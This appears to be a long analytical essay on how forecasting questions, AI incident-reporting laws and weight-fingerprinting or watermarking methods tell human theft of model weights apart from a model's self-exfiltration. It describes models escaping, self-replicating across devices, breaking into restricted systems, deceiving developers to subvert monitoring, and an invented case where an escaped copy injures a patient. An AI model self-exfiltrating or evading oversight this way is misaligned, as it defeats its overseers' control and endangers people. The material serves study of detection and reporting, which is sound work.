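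An insider counts if the attribution shows that he acted for Russian interests and not purely for personal gain. This is hard to apply to an employee who sells the weights to a Russian agent, because his motive is money and the buyer's is not. The sophistication requirement is also awkward here, since bribing someone to copy a file takes no technical skill. Another clause excludes false flags, meaning operations disguised as Russian, but only if authoritative sources uncover the disguise.

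Most of this structure would still work if "Russian actor" were changed to "a model acting without human direction". The false-flag clause would matter even more, because a thief could make his crime look like the model's doing by leaving an agent's logs behind. An earlier Manifold question, *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed to …*, required attribution to an "AI cyberattack" before 2025 and resolved NO, with six traders. The phrase "AI cyberattack" would fit either a gang using AI tools or an agent acting alone.

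The Russian question explicitly does not require Russia to deploy the model. The stolen material must be either the complete trained parameters or a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) that is at least 70 per cent complete. A rule like this would have been useful for the "incomplete models" that intruders reached at Fireworks AI. But a later clause accepts a checkpoint with "frontier capabilities" as an alternative to 70 per cent, so the question contains two different standards.

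### Questions about AI that spreads

Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* reproduces the criteria of a Metaculus question and resolves the same way. A system based on a large language model or a similar general-purpose model must replicate itself onto 50 or more devices before 2030. At least ten of these must belong to a different person or company from the rest. At least one copy must also have run and replicated in turn, so 50 copies that never run would not count.

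Under the rule on human involvement, the replication must not depend on continued human control, but people may still have some contact with the system. For example, a victim can click on a link that lets it in, and it can send stolen data back to the person who released it. A system doesn't count if it needs a deliberate signal from a human operator to keep replicating after its release. Investigators could test this by running a captured copy on an isolated network with other machines to infect and checking whether it kept spreading without instructions.

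The criteria accept either an accidental or an intentional release, and the model doesn't have to be closed. If a student built a worm around an open-weight model and released it on purpose, the question could resolve YES without any leak, theft or self-exfiltration. The probability on Manifold was 82 per cent in January 2025, with 17 traders, and the same that April, with 18. Much of that may reflect an expectation that somebody will write such a worm, so it would be a mistake to read it as an 82 per cent chance that a model escapes from a company.

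The question also measures spread rather than persistence. A worm that reached 50 devices in an afternoon and disappeared by evening would count, but an agent that rented one server and paid its own bills for three years would not, even though it fits the definition of autonomous persistence exactly.

It is less clear whether the weights must be on the infected devices. Weights appear in an example in the criteria, but the main rule refers only to an AI "system", which might include an agent that copies its text files from machine to machine while calling a model on a company's servers. The comments on Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025* settled this point for that question, which required a chain of three computers in which AI software on each installed AI software on the next against the owner's will. When someone asked about simple programs that take directions from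 an AI elsewhere, the answer was that the AI itself had to run on several independent machines, which would make it harder to shut down. The market price was 12 per cent in December 2024, with 105 traders.

The same reply gave a reason for leaving out botnets (networks of hijacked computers) that an AI controls from elsewhere. It said it is "pretty much impossible" to tell an AI-owned botnet from a "dude who uses AI to automate a botnet". This is probably right for someone watching the traffic from outside, since both could send identical commands. Investigators who seize the controlling machine have a better chance, because they may find a person's instructions or the account that pays for the machine. The objection also applies to the malware question, whose criteria require the AI to be "in charge" of the malware tools. A resolver could hardly establish that without knowing whether a person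 was giving the orders.

Manifold's *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent* resolves to the year in which either of two events first occurs. A malicious person could design a virus that has a neural network as a component and spreads across users' machines, or an AI could "unbox" and spread to new hardware to gain computing resources or avoid being turned off. According to the comments, someone taking a company's proprietary parameters does not qualify. This is the only question in the group that expressly rules out human theft.

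The "unboxing" route comes closer than anything else in these texts to the popular picture of an escape, and it makes the AI's purpose part of the test. A model that copied itself to a second machine because it had misread a backup instruction would not count, however long the copy ran. The only way to establish the purpose is through evidence that the question's creator finds "compelling (to me)". A human-designed virus would also settle the question, so the resolution year alone would not show whether the cause was a virus or an unboxed AI.

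### Questions about intent and loss of control

The word "intent" matters more in Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data*, which draws on a passage from the MIT AI Risk Initiative and runs to the end of 2045. For a YES, an AI system in real-world use must get into a system whose owner restricts access because misuse could cause serious harm, or give someone else access that its operators did not intend. A government body or international organisation, or news coverage citing one, must also treat the event as a serious security breach. Manifold had the question at 61 per cent in December 2025, with three traders, and at 60 per cent in February 2026, with five.

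Under the heading "No direct human intent", the criteria require that the people deploying or using the AI did not explicitly instruct it to break in. A broad instruction such as "improve our security" is acceptable, but "hack this lab's control system" rules the case out. Of the requirements in all the questions, this one comes closest to separating self-exfiltration from a theft that someone carries out with an agent. It depends on what people told the system, which usually exists in writing, so a resolver wouldn't have to decide what the model wanted.

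However, the heading and the rule can conflict. Suppose a thief wants a company's files but deliberately types only "find out everything you can about this company", expecting the agent to break in. The case could count as autonomous under the rule because he never explicitly asked for the breach, but the heading suggests that it shouldn't because he intended it. The question's creator or Manifold's moderators judge borderline cases in good faith, and they are supposed to be reluctant to count very ambiguous ones.

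The question is about access to restricted systems, so the answer would be YES if a model broke into a power grid's controls while running entirely on its developer's servers. A model that copied its own weights out might not qualify. The examples of restricted systems are critical infrastructure, collections of serious hacking tools, and files or services for designing dangerous biological, chemical or nuclear materials. The list is open-ended, so one could argue that a company's weight storage belongs on it.

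Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident that causes over …* has no test of exit. It covers incidents in 2026 that cause more than $100 million of damage, and it stood at 25 per cent in May of that year, with 26 traders. Its definition of "loss of control" includes an AI that "operates in ways not intended by its developers". A stolen model that commits fraud on its thief's instructions fits that phrase, because its developers didn't intend that use. But the damage must also come from the system's "uncontrolled behaviour", which suggests the case wouldn't count, because the thief was in control throughout. Nobody seems to have noticed this conflict in the question's description, which an AI wrote.

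### The question about the July 2026 agents

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some people wondered whether the agents had also taken a copy of themselves. *…but have the weights left the server* argued that OpenAI should have to show that no copy was running on someone else's computer, because the company had not noticed the escape for days. The essay's author did not think it especially likely that the weights had left, and admitted holding back at first for fear of sounding alarmist.

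The Metaculus question *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July …* concerns whether the agents exfiltrated any OpenAI model weights. In September 2026, 14 forecasters put the chance at 7 per cent. Unlike the other questions, this one specifies in advance who must have moved the weights, so there is no need to rule out a leaker or thief separately. The model doesn't have to run after the move, so an unused copy on an outside server would count. Because the question covers "any" OpenAI model weights, they could belong to a different model from the one the agents were running on.

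The essay puts the burden of proof on OpenAI to show that nothing got out, whereas the question resolves NO unless someone confirms that something did. Hugging Face could report on its own systems, where it found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. But OpenAI's weights would have left from OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI is best placed to confirm that they left and also has the most to lose by confirming it.

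If false confirmations are negligible, the 7 per cent is therefore the chance that the agents took the weights multiplied by the chance that someone would confirm the theft in time. It implies a 7 per cent chance of theft if the forecasters were certain that a theft would be confirmed by the deadline, and a 21 per cent chance if they thought confirmation had only a one-in-three chance. A question that requires confirmation thus gives a lower bound on the risk, and the gap grows as forecasters trust disclosure less.

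### LLaMA and miqu under each wording

The table applies each question to the two leaks as if the question had been open at the time. Where a question concerns a particular model or incident, the table substitutes LLaMA or miqu.

| Question | Who must move the model | Who must run it | LLaMA | miqu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "leak or hack" | A leaker or hacker | Nobody | YES | YES, if a quantised copy counts |
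| Metaculus, "stolen or leaked" | A thief or leaker | Nobody | YES | YES only if Mistral was a frontier lab |
| Metaculus, "exfiltrated" | Anyone, on the natural reading | Nobody | NO, too little compute | NO, too little compute |
| Manifold, cyberattack | An attacker of any kind | Nobody | NO, no announced cyberattack | NO, and Mistral is not on the list |
| Manifold, Russian theft | A sophisticated Russian actor | Nobody | NO | NO |
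| Manifold, 50 devices | The AI, after any kind of release | The AI, without continued human control | NO, people made the copies | NO, people made the copies |
| Manifold, AI virus | A virus or the AI | Not specified | NO | NO |
| Manifold, restricted access | No weights need move | Not specified | NO, no AI broke in | NO, no AI broke in |
| Metaculus, July 2026 agents | The agents | Nobody | NO | NO |

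Neither leak would have caused any of the questions about spreading and breaking in to resolve incorrectly. The questions about theft and leaks seem to be about nearly the same thing, but they would resolve differently from one another, mostly because of clauses unrelated to how the weights got out.

Compute is the clearest example. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per weight for every token, or word fragment, of training text. Meta trained its largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion weights, on about 1.4 trillion tokens. That works out to 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion, or roughly 5.5 × 10²³ operations, about 1/180 of a 10²⁶ threshold. The same calculation for Llama 2, on which Mistral built miqu, gives about 8.4 × 10²³. Mistral would have had to add more than a hundred times as much training of its own to reach the threshold.

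RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its day, and possibly a second. A threshold of 10²⁶ excludes every leak from that period, because by public estimates no developer had yet trained a model that large. Having a threshold makes sense, because without one the theft of a minor company's chatbot could settle a question about frontier AI. But the LLaMA leak would not have counted under this threshold, which matters to forecasters who want to use it as a precedent.

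If the cyberattack question accepted leaks as well as attacks, LLaMA would probably become a YES, because Meta is on the question's list of companies and sent a copyright notice about the copies. The miqu leak would still be a NO, even if Mistral had announced it explicitly, because Mistral is not on the list. Instead of a list, the Russian question uses a revenue test of more than $500 million a year. Meta passes that test, but Mistral, which was less than a year old when miqu leaked, does not.

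None of the question writers seems to have anticipated the ambiguity that quantisation creates. The leaked miqu file contained a rounded version of every weight. Someone could fairly argue that "the weights" of the original model never became public, or that they effectively did because the leaked file worked nearly as well. The Russian question's demand for "complete trained parameters" doesn't settle this, because the file contained all the parameters at lower precision.

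### Several questions or a panel of judges

Sempere describes two unattractive ways of handling a vague concept. The question writer can leave it vague, so that forecasters predict slightly different things, or put a great deal of effort into making it precise. The alternative is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, did in its report *Future Indices*. For AI escape, separate questions could cover whether people took a model's weights, whether a model took its own, and whether any copy ran without human help. Sempere notes that such sets of questions cost more and can be dull to forecast. Somebody also still has to decide how each question resolves.

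*AI safety forecasting questions* (Sempere, 2023), a long list of possible questions drawn up for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposes a "resolution council" to settle questions that have no natural source for an answer, such as an official statistic. A question would name the council in its criteria, and after the deadline the members would look at the evidence and give their best judgement. Forecasting researchers had already tried something similar in 2019 with volunteers who had technical expertise in AI. The group offered to rule on the meaning of terms or on what an experiment would have shown, and its organisers suggested choosing the voting members at random for each case.

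A council would be useful for facts that the question's author hadn't foreseen. It could decide that miqu's rounded weights were close enough to the originals, or that an agent that steals another company's model counts as an autonomous exit. A sensible rule would be to follow the wording unless it is ambiguous, and then to follow the author's intent. Otherwise, forecasters who read the criteria carefully could lose to people who read only the title.

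Sempere suggests that, on platforms that allow it, the council could answer some questions with a probability instead of a verdict. If the members thought there was a 30 per cent chance that a model had acted without direction, a bet on autonomous exit that pays 100 for a YES would pay 30. Forecasters who had taken the possibility seriously would get some credit, which they wouldn't if the platform voided the question.

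One drawback of the council is that forecasters would have to guess how it would rule, as with any arbiter, possibly years before anyone knew who its members were. Relying on a panel's judgement also fits poorly with Metaculus's preference for questions that can be resolved objectively. Sempere doesn't think the council would solve every problem either. One question, which is marked on the list as possibly impossible or too difficult to resolve, is how likely the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute, or some larger multiple, is to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. Another question depends on the Alignment Research Center declaring that it has found a model capable of replicating itself across the internet. That would be far easier to check, but it concerns what a model can do in a test, and a model could pass without ever having escaped.

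The more basic limitation is that a council can't compel anyone to produce the evidence it interprets. In the miqu case, its members would have had only Mensch's post, the upload page and online guesses, like everyone else. They could have debated whether an "over-enthusiastic employee" counts as a leaker, but they couldn't have made Mistral explain how it knew about him. Unless the developer chose to open its records, the council would depend on what the law required the developer to report.

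## How reporting laws classify stolen and escaped weights

The European Union and several American states now require companies that train the largest models to report some serious incidents. A forecasting question could name such a report as its resolution source, instead of relying on a chief executive's post like the one about miqu. But under the rules as of December 2026, a report would rarely show whether people or the model took the weights, and the public would not normally see it.

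### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which explains how they can comply, includes serious cybersecurity breaches among these incidents and gives "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights as an example. The term covers both theft by a hacker and a model copying itself. The deadline for reporting either is five days after the company becomes aware that its model was involved, even if nobody was hurt.

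The code's security measures also group people and models together. According to ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, the code's four requirements against insider threats include background checks on employees and sandboxes (isolated testing environments) that reduce the risk of self-exfiltration. This makes sense for a security team, because an employee and an agent may have the same access to the same storage. But a forecaster can't use the category to determine which of them was responsible.

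The contents of the report are more promising for telling stolen weights from escaped ones. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, a company must provide the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. After the first report, the company must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A root cause analysis of a self-exfiltration would almost certainly discuss whether anyone had told the agent to copy the weights.

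These reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The code does not require anyone to publish them. The code is also optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may show in some other way that it complies with the Act. That could matter for stolen or escaped weights, because the Act's own definition of a serious incident is based on results such as death or serious damage to property and does not mention weights.

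### California's four kinds of incident

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which recognises four kinds:

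| Kind of incident | Harm required | Who must have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of the weights | Death or bodily injury | Not specified |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage | The model, for example by evading its developer's or user's control |
| Loss of control of the model | Death or bodily injury | Not specified |
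| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None, but the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | The model |

The law lists weights and loss of control in separate entries, but its wording does not limit the first entry to theft or the third to escape. A model that copied out its own weights would have exfiltrated them without authority, so if someone was hurt as a result, the incident would fit both entries. A theft might also fit both, because the law does not define "loss of control" or specify who must have lost it. The fourth entry, which requires the model to have deceived its developer, would cover an agent that did so on a thief's instructions.

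The law comes closest to addressing whether a model operates on its own in its definition of catastrophic risk. One way a model can create such a risk is by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That phrase reasonably describes an agent that nobody directs. But the definition applies only to harm on the scale of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, so it would not cover an escaped model that paid its own server bills for a year without causing such harm.

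Late amendments to the bill narrowed some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A company that discovers a copy of its weights on a stranger's server therefore does not have to report it to California under the first category unless someone has been hurt. Neither the LLaMA leak nor the miqu leak would have led to a report, because both models were far below the compute threshold and no one is known to have been injured by either leak.

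The same law has a second definition of "critical safety incident" in its whistleblower protections. That definition also covers exfiltration of weights that causes damage to property or loss of it. The duty to report uses the narrower definition. A question that refers only to "a critical safety incident under SB 53" could resolve differently depending on which definition the resolver finds.

### The July 2026 test of California's law

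The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed how high the threshold is. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that the first three categories did not apply, because the incident had not caused the required harm. They found the fourth doubtful. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might just have used every available means to complete the task. The test was designed to elicit hacking ability, which is arguably different from eliciting deception. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

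The state reached the same conclusion. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the relevant committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A forecaster who took the lack of a required report as a sign that nothing serious had happened would have been badly wrong.

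In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies to study possible changes. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) called for recommendations by 16 November on several subjects, including whether reportable incidents should include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting proposals on 18 November. One would let officials order an emergency shutdown, according to the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Only an amendment to the law can change the definition of a reportable incident.

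Such an amendment could make the categories more useful to forecasters. If loss of control became reportable without an injury but theft of weights did not, a report of weights leaving without causing harm would be evidence that the model escaped on its own. This would require a definition of "loss of control" that excludes ordinary theft, which the present law doesn't have.

### New York before and after the amendment

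New York's legislature passed a broader rule in June 2025. The law firm Willkie (2025) explains that the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required a company to report an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no critical harm had yet occurred. Qualifying events included the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights, and a model autonomously behaving in ways that no user had requested.

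Of the official definitions considered here, this one came closest to separating theft from escape. One clause covered both, but a self-exfiltration would also have met the clause about autonomous behaviour, while a theft by human hackers would not. A report that cited both clauses would have been decent evidence that the model had acted on its own, but not conclusive, since a company could also cite both for a theft in which the model happened to misbehave.

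Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, who passed them as an amendment in 2026. The amendment removed the list. Arnold and Llerena point out that New York, California and Illinois now define critical safety incidents identically, so exfiltration of weights now counts in New York only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York kept its reporting deadline of 72 hours, which is shorter than California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it cannot help resolve a question about 2026.

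The public does not appear to be able to read incident reports under New York's law, although New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents wider access to them as an improvement on California's law. The new office that receives the reports will publish an annual review of "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

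| | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separates human exit from model exit** | No, "(self-)exfiltration" covers both | No, the categories overlap | No, same definition as California |
| **Covers who keeps the copy running** | Not as a category | Only where the harm is catastrophic | Only where the harm is catastrophic |
| **Injury needed to report exfiltrated weights** | No | Yes | Yes |
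| **First report due** | 5 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| **What the public sees** | No required publication | Yearly anonymised totals, from 2027 | Yearly anonymised totals, after the law takes effect |

### An invented incident at a company called Alder

Suppose that Alder, an American company that also sells its model in Europe, discovers on 3 March 2027 that a week earlier a program using an engineer's credentials copied the model's weights to a rented server in Rotterdam. Alder also learns that the copy has since broken into a pharmacy's ordering system, and that a customer is in hospital after taking the wrong medicine. Alder must report to New York by 6 March, to the AI Office by 8 March and to California by 18 March.

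California requires the report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. Alder could meet these requirements by writing that the weights left on 24 February through an employee's account, that a copy later caused an injury, and that the company had been using the model internally. If the statement is true, a working copy got outside Alder's control.

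The report doesn't show whether the engineer sold the weights, a hacker stole her password, or an agent she had left working overnight copied itself without being told to. It also doesn't show whether a criminal or the copy itself is paying for the Rotterdam server. Alder may not know the answers by 18 March. It may file an amended report when it learns more, but California doesn't require one.

If the report stays confidential, a resolver will have even less information, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. The state's yearly summary might show in 2028 that it had reviewed one incident involving exfiltrated weights, but it would not name Alder. By then, a question about whether Alder's model had escaped by the end of 2027 could have closed without the resolver seeing the report.

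The customer's injury also affects whether the copying must be reported, however the weights got out. If he had noticed the wrong label and thrown the medicine away, the copying would not have been reportable to either state as exfiltration of weights. The EU's code would still have called for a report, which only the authorities would have read, and its root cause analysis might well have identified the engineer, the hacker or the agent.

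### Using official reports in resolution criteria

Official reports still have advantages over the evidence in the LLaMA and miqu cases, where the developers could choose how much to explain. A company covered by a reporting law must report a qualifying incident to the authorities by a deadline. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, and it forbids large developers from making such statements about compliance with their own safety frameworks. A lie about how the weights got out could violate one of these rules.

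The penalties are modest. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, all of which average more than $1 million in revenue a day. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's law also excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so Alder would probably have broken no rule if it sincerely but wrongly blamed its engineer.

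The earlier a report is filed, the less likely it is to settle who was responsible. Arnold and Llerena want model theft and loss of control to be reportable even without harm, but they don't want reporting to depend on proving that control was lost or that a model was deceptive. Often nobody can prove those things until an investigation is under way, and the report is supposed to help start one. Their approach would produce more reports and earlier ones, but more of them would lack a stated cause, at least at first.

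A question writer also has to specify who files the report. California's online portal accepts reports from the public as well as from developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. If a question resolved YES when "a report of escaped weights is filed with the State of California", any member of the public could trigger a YES by filing one. The criteria should require a report by the developer, or preferably a published finding by the authority that received it.

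Information about individual incidents may become public. California's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and Snow's testimony shows that officials sometimes discuss particular incidents in public. A question could accept such a public statement as proof that weights had left the developer's control, and separately require a named authority or investigator to state who or what took them, much as the question about Russian theft sets standards for attribution. The absence of a statement should not count as evidence that no copy left.

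## What model files and transfer records can prove

An official statement that weights have left a company has to rest on evidence, usually a copy of the file or the records of the computers it passed through. This evidence can help establish whose model it is, which copy it is, and who or what moved it. It is strongest on the first point and weakest on the last, which is the only one that lets forecasters tell a theft from a self-exfiltration.

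### Whose model it is, when the file is available

Matching checksums show that a file is an unaltered copy of a model, as they did when Presser compared his LLaMA download with the torrent. But changing a single weight produces a completely different checksum, and quantisation changes nearly all the weights. Researchers have therefore developed statistical tests that can still identify an altered copy.

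*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test. A developer fills a new model with random numbers before training it, and traces of those numbers survive the training. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test may reject, is that the two models started from independent sets of random numbers.

The test compares two models' hidden units, the calculating units in their inner layers. A layer has thousands of them in an arbitrary order, since a developer could shuffle them, along with their connections, without affecting the model's answers. Unit 17 in one model will usually still resemble unit 17 in a second model made by training the first one further, but has no particular reason to resemble unit 17 in a model that another company trained separately.

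The software compares every unit in a layer of one model with every unit in the corresponding layer of the other. It finds the one-to-one pairing that makes the paired units as similar as possible overall, and then measures how closely this pairing follows the original order. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer, and d is the number of places between a unit and its partner. Suppose a layer has five units, and the best partners for units 1 to 5 are units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. The squared distances add up to 2, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the partners were instead 3, 5, 1, 2 and 4, the squared distances would add up to 22 and r would be −0.1.

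A correlation of 0.9 could be luck with five units, but with thousands, even a much weaker correlation is very unlikely to be. If the models are unrelated, every pairing is equally likely, so the researchers can calculate an exact p-value, the probability of getting a correlation at least that high by chance. They do this for each layer and combine the results.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same design, which make 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of the related models had received further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train the original. The tester sets the false positive rate by choosing a p-value threshold. A threshold of 0.01 would wrongly label about 1 per cent of unrelated pairs as related, and a far stricter one would still have identified all 69 related pairs.

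Shuffling the hidden units would defeat this version of the test, so the researchers added another that lines the units up first. This added version doesn't have the same mathematical guarantee, but its values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if only chance is at work, and its values for the related pairs were again close to zero.

The researchers also compared miqu with Llama 2, and the p-value was again too small to store. Comparing Llama 2 with the later Llama 3.1 gave 0.571. This confirms Mensch's statement that miqu was built on Llama 2, even though the leaked weights had been rounded. But it doesn't show that Mistral made the model, because anyone could have trained Llama 2 further. Showing that would require comparing the leaked file with Mistral's own.

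The same problem arises with any closed model, because the developer has the only authorised copy of the original and an outside resolver cannot run the test without the developer's help. A question could accept a result from an independent laboratory that the developer has given access, but a developer that does not want to know the result could refuse.

Modest hardware is enough to test whether two models are related. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes a test that starts from the tables of numbers the two models use to represent their vocabulary, and it doesn't require running either model. On a public benchmark, the test made no errors, while four earlier methods caught between 37 and 99 per cent of related pairs when limited to 1 per cent false positives.

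### Whose model it is, when only its answers are available

An investigator may have no model file, only access to an unfamiliar server that answers questions. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether a suspect model derives from a supposed parent by sending both the same prompts and measuring the share on which they produce the same next token. Unrelated models also agree on some prompts, so the test also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with its supposed parent no more often than with that control.

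In an invented example, the suspect agrees with the supposed parent on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 500. The average agreement is 0.55, so the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000), or about 0.022. The difference of 0.1 is about 4.5 standard errors, and one at least that large would occur by chance about four times in a million. The suspect's agreement with the parent has to exceed its agreement with every control by a significant margin, and the method uses a stricter threshold to account for the number of comparisons.

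The test was evaluated on two collections totalling more than 600 models. Of the relationships it reported, 90 to 95 per cent were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of those that existed. That is useful for deciding what to investigate, but far less conclusive than the near certainty that the weights provide. Nikolić and colleagues point out that two independently developed medical models may agree simply because they do the same job, and that badly chosen controls can make ordinary agreement look suspicious.

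Shared mistakes are better evidence that two models are related than shared correct answers. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for multiple-choice questions on which the source model reliably picks the same wrong answer and an unrelated model usually doesn't. They ask the suspect model 40 such questions, each with the options in four different orders. With false positives limited to 1 per cent, the method identified 86 of 98 related pairs (87.8 per cent) and wrongly flagged at most six of 672 unrelated pairs.

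In the same comparison, the method of Nikolić and colleagues found only 19 per cent. Much of the gap arose because many suspect models received the prompts as chat messages while the source model received plain text. When every model received plain text, the best of the older methods found 82 per cent. An investigator querying a stranger's server has little control over such details, so published error rates may be too low. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their score as the only basis for an accusation.

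A developer that recorded the order of its training texts can also use that order to test whether a suspect model is a copy. Models memorize recent training texts slightly better than earlier ones, so a copy should give slightly higher probabilities to texts from late in the training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, measure the correlation between the order of the training texts and the probability that a suspect model gives to each. If the developer shuffled the texts at random and the suspect is unrelated, any correlation is due to chance. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models, and the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six.

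Another version of the test needs only text the suspect model has written. The developer repeats the last part of its own model's training several times, with the data in a different order each time, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than the retrained versions. A few hundred tokens can be enough. This could help if an agent were posting online from a machine that nobody had found.

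Even a perfect match between answers doesn't show that any weights have left the developer. *SEAL* (2025) notes that such methods identify which model underlies a service but cannot distinguish a legitimate deployment from a stolen copy. The unfamiliar server may be passing each question to the developer's service through a stolen account and returning the reply. The developer can check this by searching its logs for the investigators' test questions. If they aren't there, a copy elsewhere becomes more likely, although an imitation of the model is still possible.

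### How later changes weaken the match

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a narrower set of examples. It changes the weights, and enough of it can make some comparisons fail. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two weight-based fingerprints gave clearly lower similarity for some fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, although the paper's own method still gave values near 1. Fine-tuning is generally more likely to disrupt output tests, because its purpose is often to change the answers. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, two independently trained models gave answers closer to Llama 2's than a programming model derived from Llama 2 did.

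Quantisation has little effect on statistical tests because it changes each weight only slightly. Merging causes more difficulty because it combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and the result is related to each. A test may correctly detect a closed model's weights in the mixture, but the question writer has to decide whether the mixture is still a copy of that model. When somebody has reused whole layers from another model, the test can sometimes identify which ones. Zhu and colleagues found that a hybrid model called StripedHyena shared its vocabulary table and some other parts with Mistral's published model.

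Distillation, which means training a new model on another's answers (as Anthropic accused Chinese companies of doing), is the case most likely to mislead a resolver. Since the new model has its own weights, a weight test will show no relationship, which is the right result for a question about escape. But the two models' answers may be similar enough to match on an output test. Zhang and Goldstein distinguish similar behaviour from shared weights for this reason.

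The related pairs that Zhang and colleagues tried to detect included distilled models, but those models started from the source model's weights and were then trained on another model's answers. The results provide little evidence about imitations built from scratch. A question that requires weights to be outside the developer's control should therefore not resolve YES on matching answers alone.

### Which copy it is

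A fingerprint also can't show which copy of a model got out, because every copy has the same one. The developer can find that out only if it gave each recipient's copy its own watermark beforehand.

A developer can mark copies of a model by changing the order of the hidden units, which is arbitrary. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes giving each recipient a copy with some parts in a different order and the connections adjusted so that the answers stay the same. For example, a developer could choose 16 possible orders for each of eight layers. Picking one of 16 records four bits, so eight layers record 32 bits. To read the mark in a leaked file, the developer applies the 16 orders to each original layer, finds which result is closest to the leaked layer, and looks up the resulting number in its list of recipients.

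A 32-bit mark has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If the values read from unrelated models are effectively random, each has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching a particular recipient's mark. Across a million unrelated models, the chance of at least one match is about 0.02 per cent.

That figure applies to one recipient. If the developer has issued 10,000 marks and checks each of the million models against all of them, it makes ten billion comparisons, and the chance of at least one false match rises to about 90 per cent. Accepting marks with up to two wrong bits also raises the risk, because 529 values then count as a match for each 32-bit mark. The chance of a false match with one recipient, across a million models, becomes about 12 per cent. An investigator normally has one suspicious file rather than a million, which makes these risks much smaller, and a longer mark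 practically removes them. Fernandez and colleagues embed 64 bytes in a model with 7 billion weights, and SEAL describes marks of 64 and 256 bits.

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a mark that also has 2³² possible values. It is for models made up of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The developer slightly changes the weights so that a secret phrase makes the router choose a particular expert. Sixteen phrases with four possible choices each give the 32 bits. Some codes are more likely than others, so 1 in 4.3 billion is only a rough estimate of the probability of a match by chance.

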